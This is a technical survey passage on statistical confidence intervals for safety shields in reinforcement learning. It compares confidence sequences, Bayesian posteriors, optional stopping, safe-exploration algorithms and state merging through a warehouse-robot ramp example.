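The reported 50-fold reduction in samples is based on these scores, but confidence sequences account for only part of it. Clopper–Pearson with halving shares improves from 19 to 1.6 when the algorithm plans looks for each pair and updates its bounds during sampling instead of in rounds. Replacing those planned looks with the Beta test lowers the score only to 1.5. A method statistically similar to the 2019 one, but with shorter rounds and a different sampling strategy, scores 22, so those two changes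 account for more than half of the 2019 method's sample count. Validity after every sample also does not by itself make a method efficient, since the Hoeffding betting sequence scores poorly.

The value test's advantage is clearer in separate tests on single distributions. Kueffner and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from distributions with 2 to 50 successors and measured the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the value. The value test was always among the best methods. It was sometimes more precise than Clopper–Pearson intervals that used the whole error budget at a single look, because those intervals still had to divide the budget among the successors.

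The required precision in the model-checking experiments ranged from 0.05 to 0.9. A tool that only has to bring its bounds within 0.7 or 0.9 of each other can stop long before it could tell a 5% risk from a 15% one, so the results on those models provide little evidence about shields with strict thresholds. Ten runs per model are also too few to measure coverage. The main evidence for coverage is the proof, though Kueffner and colleagues also tested statistically whether their implementations reached the stated confidence level on random estimation tasks.

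### Shielded learners

The model checker deliberately explores unsafe states. Kueffner and colleagues contrast this with safe online learning, where the agent has to stay safe while it explores, and refer readers to shielding for that case. Their coverage proof allows any policy, so it also applies to a shielded agent, but their sample counts do not. A model checker can send a simulated robot up the ramp until the bounds are tight, while a shielded agent may never try the ramp, in which case the ramp's interval stays at [0, 1].

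No published shielded learner appears to use confidence sequences for its transition probabilities. The closest is probably *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), which recomputes a shield as the agent collects data. Its method is designed for continuous states and assumes that the transition probabilities are combinations of known features with unknown weights. The shield keeps the agent inside a set of states where it can stay for a given number of steps with high probability.

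Hashimoto and colleagues use regression to estimate the probability of staying safe, working backwards from the last step. Their confidence bound applies to a target fixed independently of the data, but the target at each step is computed from the estimates for later steps. They therefore assume a separate, independent dataset for every step. The guarantee also covers only a set of states chosen in advance, but the algorithm uses the data to search for a suitable set. They state that if the same data are used for both the search and repeated updates, the procedure is only a practical template unless a further argument certifies the result.

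Their solution is to certify each proposed set with fresh data, collected under a fixed policy from new starting points and used only for that certification. The shield changes only if the new set passes. Each certification has confidence η, so the chance of an error still grows with the number of updates. With η = 0.95 and ten attempts, the guarantee allows a probability of up to 0.40 that at least one accepted set is wrong, unless the designer lowers the error probability allowed for each attempt.

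In a finite MDP, confidence sequences would make this extra data unnecessary. If the intervals contain the true transition probabilities, the worst-case calculation is correct for every set of states and every value function, including those the algorithm chose using the data. The agent could then use all its experience both to learn and to justify the next shield. How soon such an agent would unlock safe actions is untested, and depends on the width of the intervals and how often the shield lets the agent try those actions.

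## Bayesian and linearly updated intervals

Confidence sequences stay valid however the agent collects its data, but their extra width can keep a safe action blocked for longer. Many adaptive methods, including the default version of Brorholt and colleagues' shield, instead use narrower Bayesian estimates. A Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution that represents the designer's beliefs about the unknown probabilities before seeing data. It then combines the prior with the data to get a new distribution, the posterior.

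### Linearly updating intervals

Suilen and colleagues give each transition a prior interval from L to U and two prior strengths, n₁ and n₂, with n₁ no larger than n₂. A strength is the number of imaginary observations behind the prior. After N visits to the state-action pair, k of which led to the successor in question, the new ends are

L′ = (nL + k) / (n + N)

U′ = (nU + k) / (n + N).

Normally n is the larger strength, n₂. If some successor's observed frequency lies above its interval, the upper ends use n₁ instead, which gives the new data more weight. If some frequency lies below its interval, the lower ends use n₁. After each update, both strengths grow by N.

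In the experiments, every prior interval runs from 0.0001 to 0.9999, with strengths of 5 and 10. Suppose the ramp leads only to a fall or the dock, and 5 of 100 trips end in a fall. The updated interval for the probability of a fall runs from 5.001/110 ≈ 0.045 to 14.999/110 ≈ 0.136, so a shield with θ = 0.15 allows the agent to take the ramp.

An interval can also widen when the data contradict it. Suppose the ramp has all three outcomes, and the designer believes the risk of a fall is between 0.02 and 0.05 but has no opinion about skids and arrivals. Ten trips then end in 4 falls, 1 skid and 5 arrivals. The lower end becomes (10 × 0.02 + 4)/20 = 0.21 and the upper end (5 × 0.05 + 4)/15 ≈ 0.283, so the width grows from 0.03 to 0.073. With only two outcomes and the default prior, the published rule never widens an interval, because one frequency is too low exactly when the other is too high,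 so both ends use n₁ and move closer together.

The widening also shrinks as data accumulate. After 10,000 visits the strengths are 10,005 and 10,010, so the update gives nearly the same interval with either one.

### What these intervals leave out

Each formula gives the posterior mean for one prior, so the interval shows how much the estimates from different priors differ. It does not account for random variation in the data. With the default prior, its width is about 10/(N + 10), which shrinks much faster than the typical error of the observed frequency, proportional to 1/√N, so coverage falls as data accumulate. The table shows this for a true risk of 0.05, with all the trips processed in one update.

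| Trips | Interval if exactly 5% end in a fall | Chance that the interval contains 0.05 | Chance that it lies entirely below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 to 0.136 | 61% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.0495 to 0.0594 | 46% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.0500 to 0.0509 | 18% | 33% |

Only the errors in the last column can make a shield unsafe. They become more common but smaller, so with a lot of data they matter only for actions whose true risk is close to the threshold. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee the intervals contain the true MDP, but they describe it as tighter than the alternatives and sound in experiments.

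### The comparison with Hoeffding's intervals

In the main experiments, Suilen and colleagues compared four ways of learning an MDP: their linearly updating intervals, Hoeffding's intervals with an error rate of 0.01, the confidence regions of UCRL2, and point estimates. The six test problems were a chain of 30 states, aircraft collision avoidance, a slippery grid with traps, a choice among 99 gambles, and two versions of a betting game. After each update, they computed the best policy for the worst case and measured its performance in the true MDP. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

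The linearly updating intervals were the first to produce an optimal policy in every environment, although Hoeffding's intervals did about as well on the chain and the grid. On the chain, both led to wrong actions early on but recovered within about 100 trajectories, while UCRL2 needed more than 100,000. Suilen and colleagues attribute this slowness to UCRL2's broader exploration, but its rounded formula probably also contributed, because it gives far wider intervals than the proof requires.

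The worst-case calculation often overstated a policy's true performance when it used point estimates, but it was generally, though not always, conservative with the three interval methods. The linearly updating intervals gave the most accurate predictions. Changing their prior strengths, from 5 and 15 up to 40 and 50, made little difference on the grid.

None of this measures coverage. A worst-case calculation sets many transitions to the unfavourable ends of their intervals at once, so its overall prediction can be conservative even when several intervals miss the true probabilities. This helps a shield less when a single transition decides whether an action is safe. The Hoeffding results are also hard to interpret, because if the code uses the printed formula, which divides the radius by the number of transitions, those intervals were much too narrow to have their stated coverage.

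In another test, Suilen and colleagues swapped the chain's transition probabilities partway through learning. Unlike UCRL2 and the point estimates, the linearly updating intervals with capped strengths led to an optimal policy both before and after the change. They left out Hoeffding's intervals because that method's guarantee assumes a fixed distribution.

### Risk from a Dirichlet posterior

A full posterior does account for random variation. The usual prior for next-state probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter for each successor. Each observed transition adds 1 to the parameter of the successor it reached, and the posterior mean for a successor is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. If there are two successors and both parameters start at 1, the prior is uniform over the fall probability p.

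Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, use these posteriors to restrict an agent while it learns, extending a 2020 method by Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening. The agent can see which nearby states are unsafe. For each action, it calculates the expected risk over the next few steps from the posterior means, assuming that it then behaves as safely as possible. It also estimates the variance V of that risk, by treating the risk as a linear function of the transition probabilities near their means. Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how far a variable exceeds its mean, then gives an upper limit

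Φ = expected risk + √( V · C / (1 − C) )

for a required confidence C. The agent may take the action if Φ is at most a chosen maximum. If no action qualifies, the agent takes one with the lowest expected risk.

For the ramp, a uniform prior and 5 falls in 100 trips give an expected risk of 6/102 ≈ 0.059 and a standard deviation of 0.023. With C = 0.9, Φ is 0.059 + 3 × 0.023 ≈ 0.128, while the exact posterior limit is 0.090. Cantelli's inequality gives a looser bound because it uses only the mean and variance, which also makes it easy to apply to risks over several steps.

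As the agent revisits a state, the required confidence falls towards zero and Φ approaches the expected risk, so the agent eventually chooses actions by a point estimate again.

Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a slippery bridge, where each move has a 4% chance of going in a random wrong direction. The table gives averages over ten agents with five available actions.

| Prior | Maximum risk | Episodes | Crossed safely | Entered an unsafe state |
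|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uniform | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weakly informative | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| No restriction | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

With the uniform prior and a strict limit, every action near an unsafe state looked too risky. The agent fell back on the action that seemed safest, often the first one it had tried without getting closer to danger, and kept repeating it.

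The accurate prior led to more accidents than the weakly informative one. It correctly set the chance of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe cell at 1%, so the agent walked beside such cells. The weak prior set that chance at 6.25%, and the agent stayed away from them. But excessive caution did not always help, because when the agent could also move diagonally, the same weak prior and limit gave 14.5 failures and only 17.6 safe crossings in 500 episodes.

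### Why the stopping rule drops out

Many Bayesians hold that how data collection ended has no bearing on the conclusions. Rouder (2014) quotes this view from Lindley (1957) and from Edwards et al. (1963), who wrote that stopping rules are "irrelevant to data interpretation".

The mathematics supports this, and it applies to a shielded agent too. The probability of a whole history is a product of two parts:

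(probabilities of the agent's choices) × (probabilities of the transitions).

The agent uses only what it has seen so far to choose actions, change its shield and decide when to stop. Given that history, the probability of these decisions is therefore the same for every candidate set of transition probabilities, and it cancels when we compute the posterior. Five falls in 100 trips give the same posterior whether the designer planned 100 trips or planned to stop at the fifth fall.

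A 95% credible interval is a range that has 95% probability under the posterior. Suppose we draw p from the prior, let the agent collect data and stop by any rule that is sure to stop, and compute the interval I. For every possible dataset, the posterior probability that I contains p is 0.95, so the average over all datasets is also 0.95:

P(p ∈ I) = E[ P(p ∈ I | data) ] = 0.95.

The probability on the left averages over values of p drawn from the prior. It doesn't have to be 0.95 for any particular p.

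### The same rule with the true risk held fixed

Suppose a designer starts from a uniform prior and checks the posterior after every trip. The ramp opens as soon as the posterior probability of a risk below 0.15 reaches 95%, and the designer gives up after 100 trips. The posterior's 95% upper limit on the risk equals the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval with δ = 0.1, computed as if there had been one more safe trip. The ramp therefore opens after 18 trips with no falls, 29 with one or 39 with two, in each case one trip sooner than with Clopper–Pearson. The exact chances of wrongly opening it are as follows.

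| True risk of the ramp | Chance that it opens within 100 trips |
|---|---|
| Just above 0.15 | 16% |
| 0.16 | 12% |
| 0.20 | 3.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.2% |

If we instead draw the risk of each ramp uniformly between 0 and 1, about 11% of the ramps open, and 4.7% of those have a risk above 0.15. The Bayesian guarantee of at most 5% holds because very dangerous ramps almost never open.

However, in a warehouse where the true risk is 0.16, every posterior that opens the ramp is misleading, and this happens with probability 12%, more than twice the nominal 5%. Without the limit of 100 trips, a ramp with a risk just above 0.15 almost certainly opens eventually, as it does with Clopper–Pearson. The coverage of the final interval can therefore fall almost to zero for some values of p, even though its average over the prior stays correct.

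### The dispute among statisticians

Psychologists and statisticians have argued about whether the stopping rule matters for Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Rouder simulated experiments that stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. Among simulations that ended with given odds, the two hypotheses had produced the data in that proportion, so the odds kept their meaning. Sanborn, Hills and colleagues (2014) conceded that this interpretation was correct under any stopping rule, but replied that the rule can still influence which data a researcher collects.

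de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, point out that Rouder drew the true effect from the prior in each simulation where there was one. They repeated this kind of experiment with one fixed effect. With a planned sample size the odds were only slightly off, but when the results determined when to stop, the stated odds were much too high in experiments that ended early. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, call the stricter requirement strong calibration, meaning that the odds should be right for each parameter value and not only on average.

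De Heide and Grünwald accept that optional stopping is harmless for someone who truly believes the prior, and they test belief by willingness to bet. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for a single probability, favours values near 0 and 1. Anyone who believed it should accept a gamble that pays 11 cents if the probability is within 0.01 of either extreme and costs 100 cents if it is within 0.01 of one half. Most of the Bayesians they asked were willing to use the prior but declined the gamble. The form of Jeffreys' prior also depends on the stopping rule, so the argument that the rule cancels out does not apply to it.

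One answer is that waiting for misleading evidence usually fails. Wagenmakers and Gronau (2019), introducing the preprint *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, show a Bayes factor that increasingly favours a true null hypothesis as data accumulate, so a researcher waiting for it to support the false alternative would probably wait in vain. De Heide and Grünwald agree when the null hypothesis is a single value, because the Bayes factor is then a martingale under that value. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching odds of 10 to 1 against a true value is at most 10%.

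That answer does not solve the problem with the designer's credible interval, because calculating the posterior probability that the risk is below 0.15 involves comparing two ranges of values rather than testing a single value.

### Deploying a shield in one warehouse

A company with hundreds of similar ramps could estimate the distribution of their risks and use it as the prior. If the estimate is good, the 5% is then a real frequency, meaning that at most about one in twenty of the ramps that open is too dangerous. This guarantee suits a company that cares about the total number of accidents.

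The operator of a single warehouse has one ramp with one unknown risk. A coverage guarantee limits the chance of misleading data whatever that risk is. A credible interval gives the same assurance only on average over imagined warehouses whose ramp risks are distributed according to the prior. A uniform prior makes a risk between 0.9 and 1 as likely as one between 0 and 0.1, which few warehouse designers would believe of a ramp they were thinking of using.

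With one binary outcome and plenty of data, the prior has little influence, because a uniform prior amounts to one extra safe trip. The prior can matter much more when an action has many successors. A uniform prior over all distributions on m successors affects the upper limit for each of them like m − 1 extra trips that led elsewhere. With 20 successors, one of them a fall, the prior probability that the risk of a fall exceeds 0.15 is 0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.046. A designer who requires 95% confidence would therefore open the ramp before the first trip.

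A designer with useful prior knowledge can instead put it into the Beta mixture of a confidence sequence, which keeps its coverage even if the prior is bad.

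## Exploring only from a set already known to be safe

Intervals computed without data run from 0 to 1, so they are valid but uninformative. With these intervals, a robust shield with no fallback blocks every action that might lead to an unsafe state. A better interval formula does not help, because the agent never tries the blocked actions and so collects no data about them.

Suppose a robot can leave a junction only by one of two ramps, and one of them is certain to destroy it. The robot doesn't know which ramp is fatal, so it chooses the left one with the same probability in either case. Its probabilities of taking the fatal ramp in the two cases therefore sum to one, so at least one of them is at least one half. No statistical method can avoid this, so a guarantee that covers the first step has to start from prior knowledge. Some methods start from a set of actions known to be safe, and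 others from a complete safe policy.

### Practising where a mistake does no harm

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, compare the problem to that of a tightrope walker, who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), knows which state-action pairs are immediately dangerous, but not which actions lead to danger later. It also starts with three other pieces of knowledge:

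- An initial safe set of state-action pairs. None of them is dangerous, and every state they can lead to has another action in the set, so the agent can stay inside forever. It can also travel between any two states in the set.
- A minimum transition probability, p_min.
- Analogies between state-action pairs. Each analogy matches the possible next states of one pair with those of another and gives a number Δ. The absolute differences between the matched probabilities add up to at most Δ.

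Analogies let the agent learn about actions it has never taken. If the distribution for a practice ramp is within ε of the observed frequencies, the distribution for the real ramp is within ε + Δ of the matching frequencies. For each state-action pair, ASE selects the analogous pair with the smallest ε + Δ.

The same idea would work for a shield with a violation threshold. Suppose the robot falls 50 times in 1,000 trips on a low practice ramp, so the Beta confidence sequence at δ = 0.1 has an upper end of 0.078. If Δ = 0.1, the probability of a fall can differ between the ramps by at most Δ/2 = 0.05. The real ramp's risk is then at most 0.128, so a shield with θ = 0.15 can allow the robot onto it before the robot has tried it. As with a simulator, this bound is only as reliable as the assumed similarity between the ramps.

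### How the safe set grows

ASE allows no risk. It adds an action to the safe set only when it can rule out every path to danger, so it would never use a ramp with a 5% chance of a fall. This requires knowing which next states are possible, but not how likely they are. Once the total uncertainty for a pair is below p_min/2, any next state without a matching observation must have a probability below p_min and is therefore impossible.

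Whenever the intervals change, the algorithm collects all the harmless pairs outside the safe set whose next states it now knows. It then removes three kinds of pair:

1. pairs that the agent cannot reach from the safe set;
2. pairs from which it cannot get back;
3. pairs that might lead to a state with no safe action left.

Removing one pair can disqualify another, so the algorithm repeats these checks until nothing changes, then adds the remaining pairs to the safe set. For tasks of fixed length, *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) similarly defines an action as safe if its immediate cost is within the limit and all its possible next states are safe.

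The agent first plans the most rewarding route that its confidence intervals allow. If the route leaves the safe set, the agent tries only those actions inside the set that could help prove the route safe.

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. They also bound the number of steps on which its expected future reward is more than a chosen amount below that of the best safe policy. This bound requires enough analogies, meaning that every safe action at the edge of the safe set must have a way back on which each action closely resembles one inside the set. Without these analogies, the agent remains safe but may never find the best safe policy.

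### A cap on the visits that count

The agent chooses its own samples, so the proof has to allow for random visit counts. ASE does this by ignoring all visits to a pair after the first m. Each of the |S||A| pairs therefore has at most m intervals based on data, and each interval gets an error budget of

δ_T = δ / (2|S||A|m).

By the union bound, the chance that any of the confidence intervals is ever wrong is at most δ/2. The other half of δ covers the bound on learning time. The proof handles the intervals in two sentences, using Strehl and Littman's result that a fixed-sample bound can be applied at each possible count.

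The cap keeps the union bound finite even if the agent runs forever. Giving each successive interval a smaller share of the error budget, or using a confidence sequence, would do the same without discarding data. Choosing the best analogy and enlarging the safe set use none of the error budget, because both are calculated from intervals that are all correct at once.

The intervals themselves are wide. After n visits, the absolute errors in a pair's next-state probabilities add up to at most

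√( 2 (ln(2^|S| − 2) + ln(1/δ_T)) / n ).

A model with 150 states, eight actions, p_min = 0.3 and δ = 0.1 is about the size of the safe part of one of the test environments. In this model, it takes about 11,000 visits to a single state-action pair to bring this limit below p_min/2 = 0.15. Most of that number comes from the term 2^|S|, which allows for any combination of next states. But if every possible next state has a probability of at least 0.3, there can be at most three. Replacing 2^|S| with 2³ reduces the requirement to about 1,700 visits.

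The designer doesn't need these intervals if safety is the only goal. If a next state has probability 0.3 or more, the chance that it doesn't appear in the first 30 visits is at most 0.7³⁰, or about 0.00002. Over 1,200 pairs with at most three next states each, the chance of missing any of them is at most about 0.08. So 30 visits per pair are enough to list the possible next states, provided the designer fixes this number in advance and p_min is correct.

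### Unsafe states in the experiments

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in two environments. One is a grid with a central island of safe cells and four smaller islands around it, separated by dangerous cells that the agent can jump over. The agent lands to the left or right of its target 60% of the time. The other is a platform game in which the height of a jump depends on whether the agent stands on sand, ice or concrete. In both, the agent can practise on the first island before it tries to leave.

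| Algorithm | Average unsafe states, grid | Average unsafe states, platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 0 | 0 |
| Strehl and Littman's method | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max, which explores everything | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy, which often acts at random | 915 | 768 |

Versions of R-Max and ε-greedy restricted to the growing safe set also reached no unsafe states, but they took many more poor actions than ASE before finding a good policy.

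The experiments show that the restriction prevents many accidents, but they do not measure coverage. None of the five trials reached an unsafe state, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 45% on the probability that a run reaches one. The agent also received correct analogies, so the results do not show what happens when two actions are less similar than the designer believes.

### A safe policy with room to spare

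In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must keep its expected total cost in each episode below a limit. What it knows at the start is instead a baseline policy that stays below this limit with a margin. If a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost is the probability of a fall, so the limit plays the same role as θ for a shield that bounds the total risk of an episode.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, describe an algorithm of this kind. For each transition at each step of the episode, it uses the radius

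√( 4p̂(1 − p̂)L / n ) + 14L / (3n), with L = ln(2SAHK/δ).

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode and K is the number of episodes. The agent can visit a state-action pair at a given step at most once per episode, so there are at most K possible counts, and the proof takes a union bound over them. The designer must therefore choose K before training. Liu and colleagues, whose algorithm also starts from a known safe policy and learns without violations, justify the same union bound with lists of next states drawn in advance.

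DOPE then adds a penalty for uncertainty to the estimated cost of every action and considers only policies whose penalised cost is within the limit. Among these, it favours policies that could turn out to be rewarding, which encourages exploration. At first there may be no policy whose penalised cost is low enough, so the agent follows the baseline for a set number of episodes. Bura and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, the policies used in all K episodes meet the limit.

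The limit applies to expected cost, so "zero violation" in this literature does not rule out accidents. Bura and colleagues warn that a system might still enter harmful states a small fraction of the time, which is unacceptable in some applications.

### The price of the penalty

In one experiment, a device streams media with a buffer of 0 to 20 packets. Each episode has 10 steps, and the agent may use a fast service at most 5 times per episode on average. Suppose K = 100,000 and δ = 0.1, so L ≈ 20.5. The term 14L/(3n) alone, summed over the 21 possible next states and multiplied by H = 10, gives a penalty of about 20,100/n at each step. Since n cannot exceed the number of past episodes, no policy can pass the safety check until the agent has followed the baseline for about 40,000 episodes.

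The buffer can change by at most one packet per step, so only three next states are possible. Telling the algorithm this reduces the minimum to about 5,800 episodes. Here, knowing the transition graph matters more than any refinement of the interval formula.

Bura and colleagues ran this test and two others with 20 random seeds each. They calculated each policy's expected cost from the true transition probabilities. DOPE never exceeded the limit. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues never did either, but it kept to the baseline for so long that it earned little reward. An algorithm that was optimistic about costs exceeded the limit substantially.

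These experiments also don't measure coverage. With no violations in 20 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a violation in a run is 14%. One of the three environments could not have revealed a coverage problem, because its transitions are deterministic and the observed frequencies are correct from the first visit. In the other two, the penalty is so large that a policy could easily stay within the limit even if several intervals were wrong.

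### Using the margin to explore

A baseline with a margin can pay for exploration even when the new policy's risk is completely unknown. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse S-OPS, an algorithm from 2025 that tosses a weighted coin before each episode to decide between the baseline and a new policy. Let β be an upper bound on the baseline's cost, d the margin between β and the limit, and w the new policy's worst-case cost. If w is above the limit, the agent follows the new policy with probability

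d / (w − β).

Suppose a robot may fall in at most 5% of episodes, and its usual detour has a risk of at most 1%. A new policy takes a ramp that the robot knows nothing about, so w = 1. The robot can take the ramp in 0.04/0.99, or about 4%, of episodes. Even if it always fell on the ramp, the total risk would be 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 1 ≈ 0.05. Once data reduce w to 0.15, the robot can take the ramp in 29% of episodes, and once w is at most 0.05, it can do so every time. Brorholt and colleagues' agent also tries blocked actions occasionally, but their shield does not account for the risk of doing so.

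The limit applies to the risk before the coin toss. In the 4% of episodes that use the ramp, the risk could be anything up to 1, so a shield that checks each decision separately would still block the ramp. Mixing suits an operator who cares about the number of accidents over many episodes. If the operator cannot accept even one accident, the margin is zero, and the agent needs analogies or another source of information about the ramp.

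S-OPS explores much more readily than DOPE because it never sets w above an episode's maximum possible cost. In the streaming example, that maximum is 10, but DOPE's penalty for an untried action is about 20,100, so its plan can include that action with a probability of at most about 1 in 4,000. With a baseline cost of 1, S-OPS could follow an untried policy in 4/9 (44%) of episodes.

A small margin still makes learning slow. Zuo and Stradi propose an algorithm that first uses the known baseline to search for a safer one, then relies on the safer one to explore. Let ρ be the largest margin that any policy achieves. Over T episodes, the reward lost compared with the best safe policy grows roughly as

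√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

They prove that no algorithm that stays within the limit in every episode can in general improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Halving the initial margin doubles the second term, whatever intervals the algorithm uses.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the zero-violation guarantee to linear function approximation, which can handle much larger state spaces. Its algorithm falls back on the safe baseline policy only a logarithmic number of times.

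### Learning without a known safe policy

A designer who knows no safe policy can instead accept some violations and limit their total. A second algorithm by Liu and colleagues needs only the cost of some safe policy, not the policy itself. With high probability, its total excess cost stays below a constant however many episodes it runs.

That total allows cautious episodes to cancel out dangerous ones. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that the excess from the dangerous episodes alone can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, even when the net total is zero. Its guarantees include a bound that doesn't allow this cancellation, but they don't ensure that any particular episode is safe.

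Other methods confine violations to a learning phase. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first estimates a safe policy, and total violations during this phase are bounded in proportion to its length. With high probability, every later policy is safe. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), the zero-violation guarantee applies only to the policy returned at the end, so the agent may exceed the limit while collecting data.

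## Shields on merged states and changing environments

Every correction so far assumes that each state-action pair has one fixed distribution over next states. The models behind shields often violate this assumption. Designers merge states that look alike to keep a model small, so the result of an action can depend on which of the merged states the agent is in. The environment can also change over time. In both cases the data come from a mixture of distributions, and the next policy may face a different mixture. Correcting for random visit counts, early stopping or repeated updates does not remove this mismatch.

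### Two ramp entrances on one map

Suppose the warehouse map shows a single ramp entrance where there are two. The risk of a fall is 0.01 from the dry east side and 0.20 from the wet west side. If 90% of trips start in the east, the average risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. If 10% do, it is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.181.

A new shield can cause that shift. After 10,000 trips, mostly from the east, about 290 have ended in a fall. The Clopper–Pearson interval with δ = 0.1 runs from 0.026 to 0.032, so a shield with θ = 0.15 keeps the ramp open. The next shield update closes the east corridor because of an unrelated hazard, so the robot arrives mostly from the west. Its risk of falling on the ramp rises to 0.181, although nothing in the building has changed.

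More data from the old policy narrows the interval around 0.029 and, if the designer pools old and new trips, delays the correction. If the old data consist of 100 trips with 3 falls, the interval's upper end rises above 0.15 after about 100 new trips. With 10,000 old trips, this takes about 35,000 new trips, more than 6,000 of which end in a fall.

### What the interval still covers

The argument from a list written in advance fails here because each real state in the merged pair has its own list, and the policy determines which list the next entry comes from. A confidence sequence fails for the same reason. Its running product is a martingale only for a candidate that equals the risk on every trip, and no such candidate exists.

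*An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that the outcomes are not even independent. In its example, the first of two merged states leads to a state B with probability 0.6, and the second with probability 0.4. The process returns to the first state after B and to the second otherwise. Starting from the first state, the chance that the second exit leads to B is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but it is 0.6 if the first exit led to B.

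A martingale bound still applies if we compare each outcome with the risk of the real state the agent started from, instead of one common p. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then bounds the difference between the observed frequency and the average of the real states' risks, weighted by how often the agent visited each state. Starre and colleagues prove this for whole next-state distributions, with a radius about twice the usual one and a cap on the number of visits used.

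The bound therefore describes the visits the agent has already made. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that no fixed weighting exists when an algorithm updates its policy, and so describes learning on merged states as a sequence of different abstract MDPs. According to *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the mismatch can cause algorithms with proven limits on their errors to make arbitrarily many mistakes.

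### When merging does no harm

Merging states is harmless if no class contains both safe and unsafe states and, for every action, all the states in a class have the same probability of moving to each of the other classes. Each action in a class then has a single distribution over next classes, so the list argument and all the earlier repairs work again.

Two states need more than equal immediate risk to share a class. If two corridors are both free of falls but one leads to the wet entrance and the other to the dry one, the corridors can share a class only if the entrances do. The designer can ignore whether the robot is carrying a parcel, as long as the parcel affects only the reward.

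The safety abstraction of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues meets this condition by definition. They require merged states to have the same safety labels, the same available actions and, for each action, the same set of possible distributions over merged classes. In an ordinary MDP each set contains one distribution, so merged states must have the same probability of moving to each merged class under each action. Without this last requirement, the abstraction would have no true probabilities for the learned intervals to contain.

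They add that a simulator of the abstraction is enough to collect the samples. That is convenient when the condition holds, but the designer cannot use the simulator to check whether it holds. A simulator that always starts the robot on the east side would give a risk near 0.01 no matter how many samples the designer drew.

The optimality theorem also assumes that each history of merged states corresponds to only one history of real states. Without this assumption, the shield might block a policy that is safe because of details that the merged states omit. Soundness does not depend on this assumption.

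A shield is also usable when the condition holds only approximately. Starre and colleagues allow the probabilities of merged states to differ by at most η_T. The visit-weighted average is therefore within η_T of the value for each real state in the class, so widening a valid interval for the average by η_T on each side covers every state's value. The worst-case calculation remains sound because it already allows a different distribution at each step. For the two entrances, η_T = 0.19, which raises the upper end of the interval from 0.032 to 0.222, so the shield closes the ramp. The designer has to know η_T beforehand, since the data may contain few visits to the dangerous state.

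### Learning the merged states from the agent's own traces

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, do not assume that the designer knows the transition graph. Their method learns the merged model itself, in a loop with three steps:

1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes under the current shield, which at first allows everything. The shield restricts random exploration too.
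2. An algorithm called IOALERGIA learns an MDP from all the traces collected so far.
3. A model checker computes a new shield, which blocks an action if its probability of staying safe for two steps is below 95% of the best available.

Before the second step, the designer chooses a function that reduces each state to what matters for safety. In the experiments, which used grids with pits, the function keeps the terrain of the agent's tile and which neighbouring tiles are pits. IOALERGIA arranges the reduced traces in a tree, where traces with the same beginning share a branch, and merges nodes whose later observations do not differ significantly. It then uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, without confidence intervals.

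The reduction alone does not meet the condition for harmless merging. Two plain tiles with no pit beside them look identical, even if a step right leads to the edge of a pit from one and to open ground from the other. IOALERGIA can often separate such tiles by what the agent saw on the way there, but two problems remain.

A test can fail to detect a difference that exists. The standard form of the test compares frequencies using a Hoeffding bound. At a 5% significance level, it would merge two nodes with observed risks of 0.01 and 0.20, visited in a ratio of 90:10, if they had fewer than about 900 visits in total, unless later observations distinguished them.

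The agent also chooses actions by its exact coordinates, which the learned model does not contain. Suppose two tiles have produced the same observations so far, and the agent moves up only from the safer one. The merged state's estimate for moving up then comes only from the safer tile, so the action looks safe. When the policy changes and the agent starts moving up from the other tile, that estimate is wrong, however many traces it is based on.

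In the training model, an action that the agent has never tried in a learned state leaves the agent where it is. The shield therefore treats the action as having no effect on safety, which encourages exploration. For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose assuming instead that an untried action leads to a violation. That assumption protects against missing data but not against data from the wrong mixture.

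They tested the loop on 24 slippery grids, in three shapes and eight sizes, with 30 rounds of learning and 30 repetitions each.

| Shape | Smaller grids | Larger grids |
|---|---|---|
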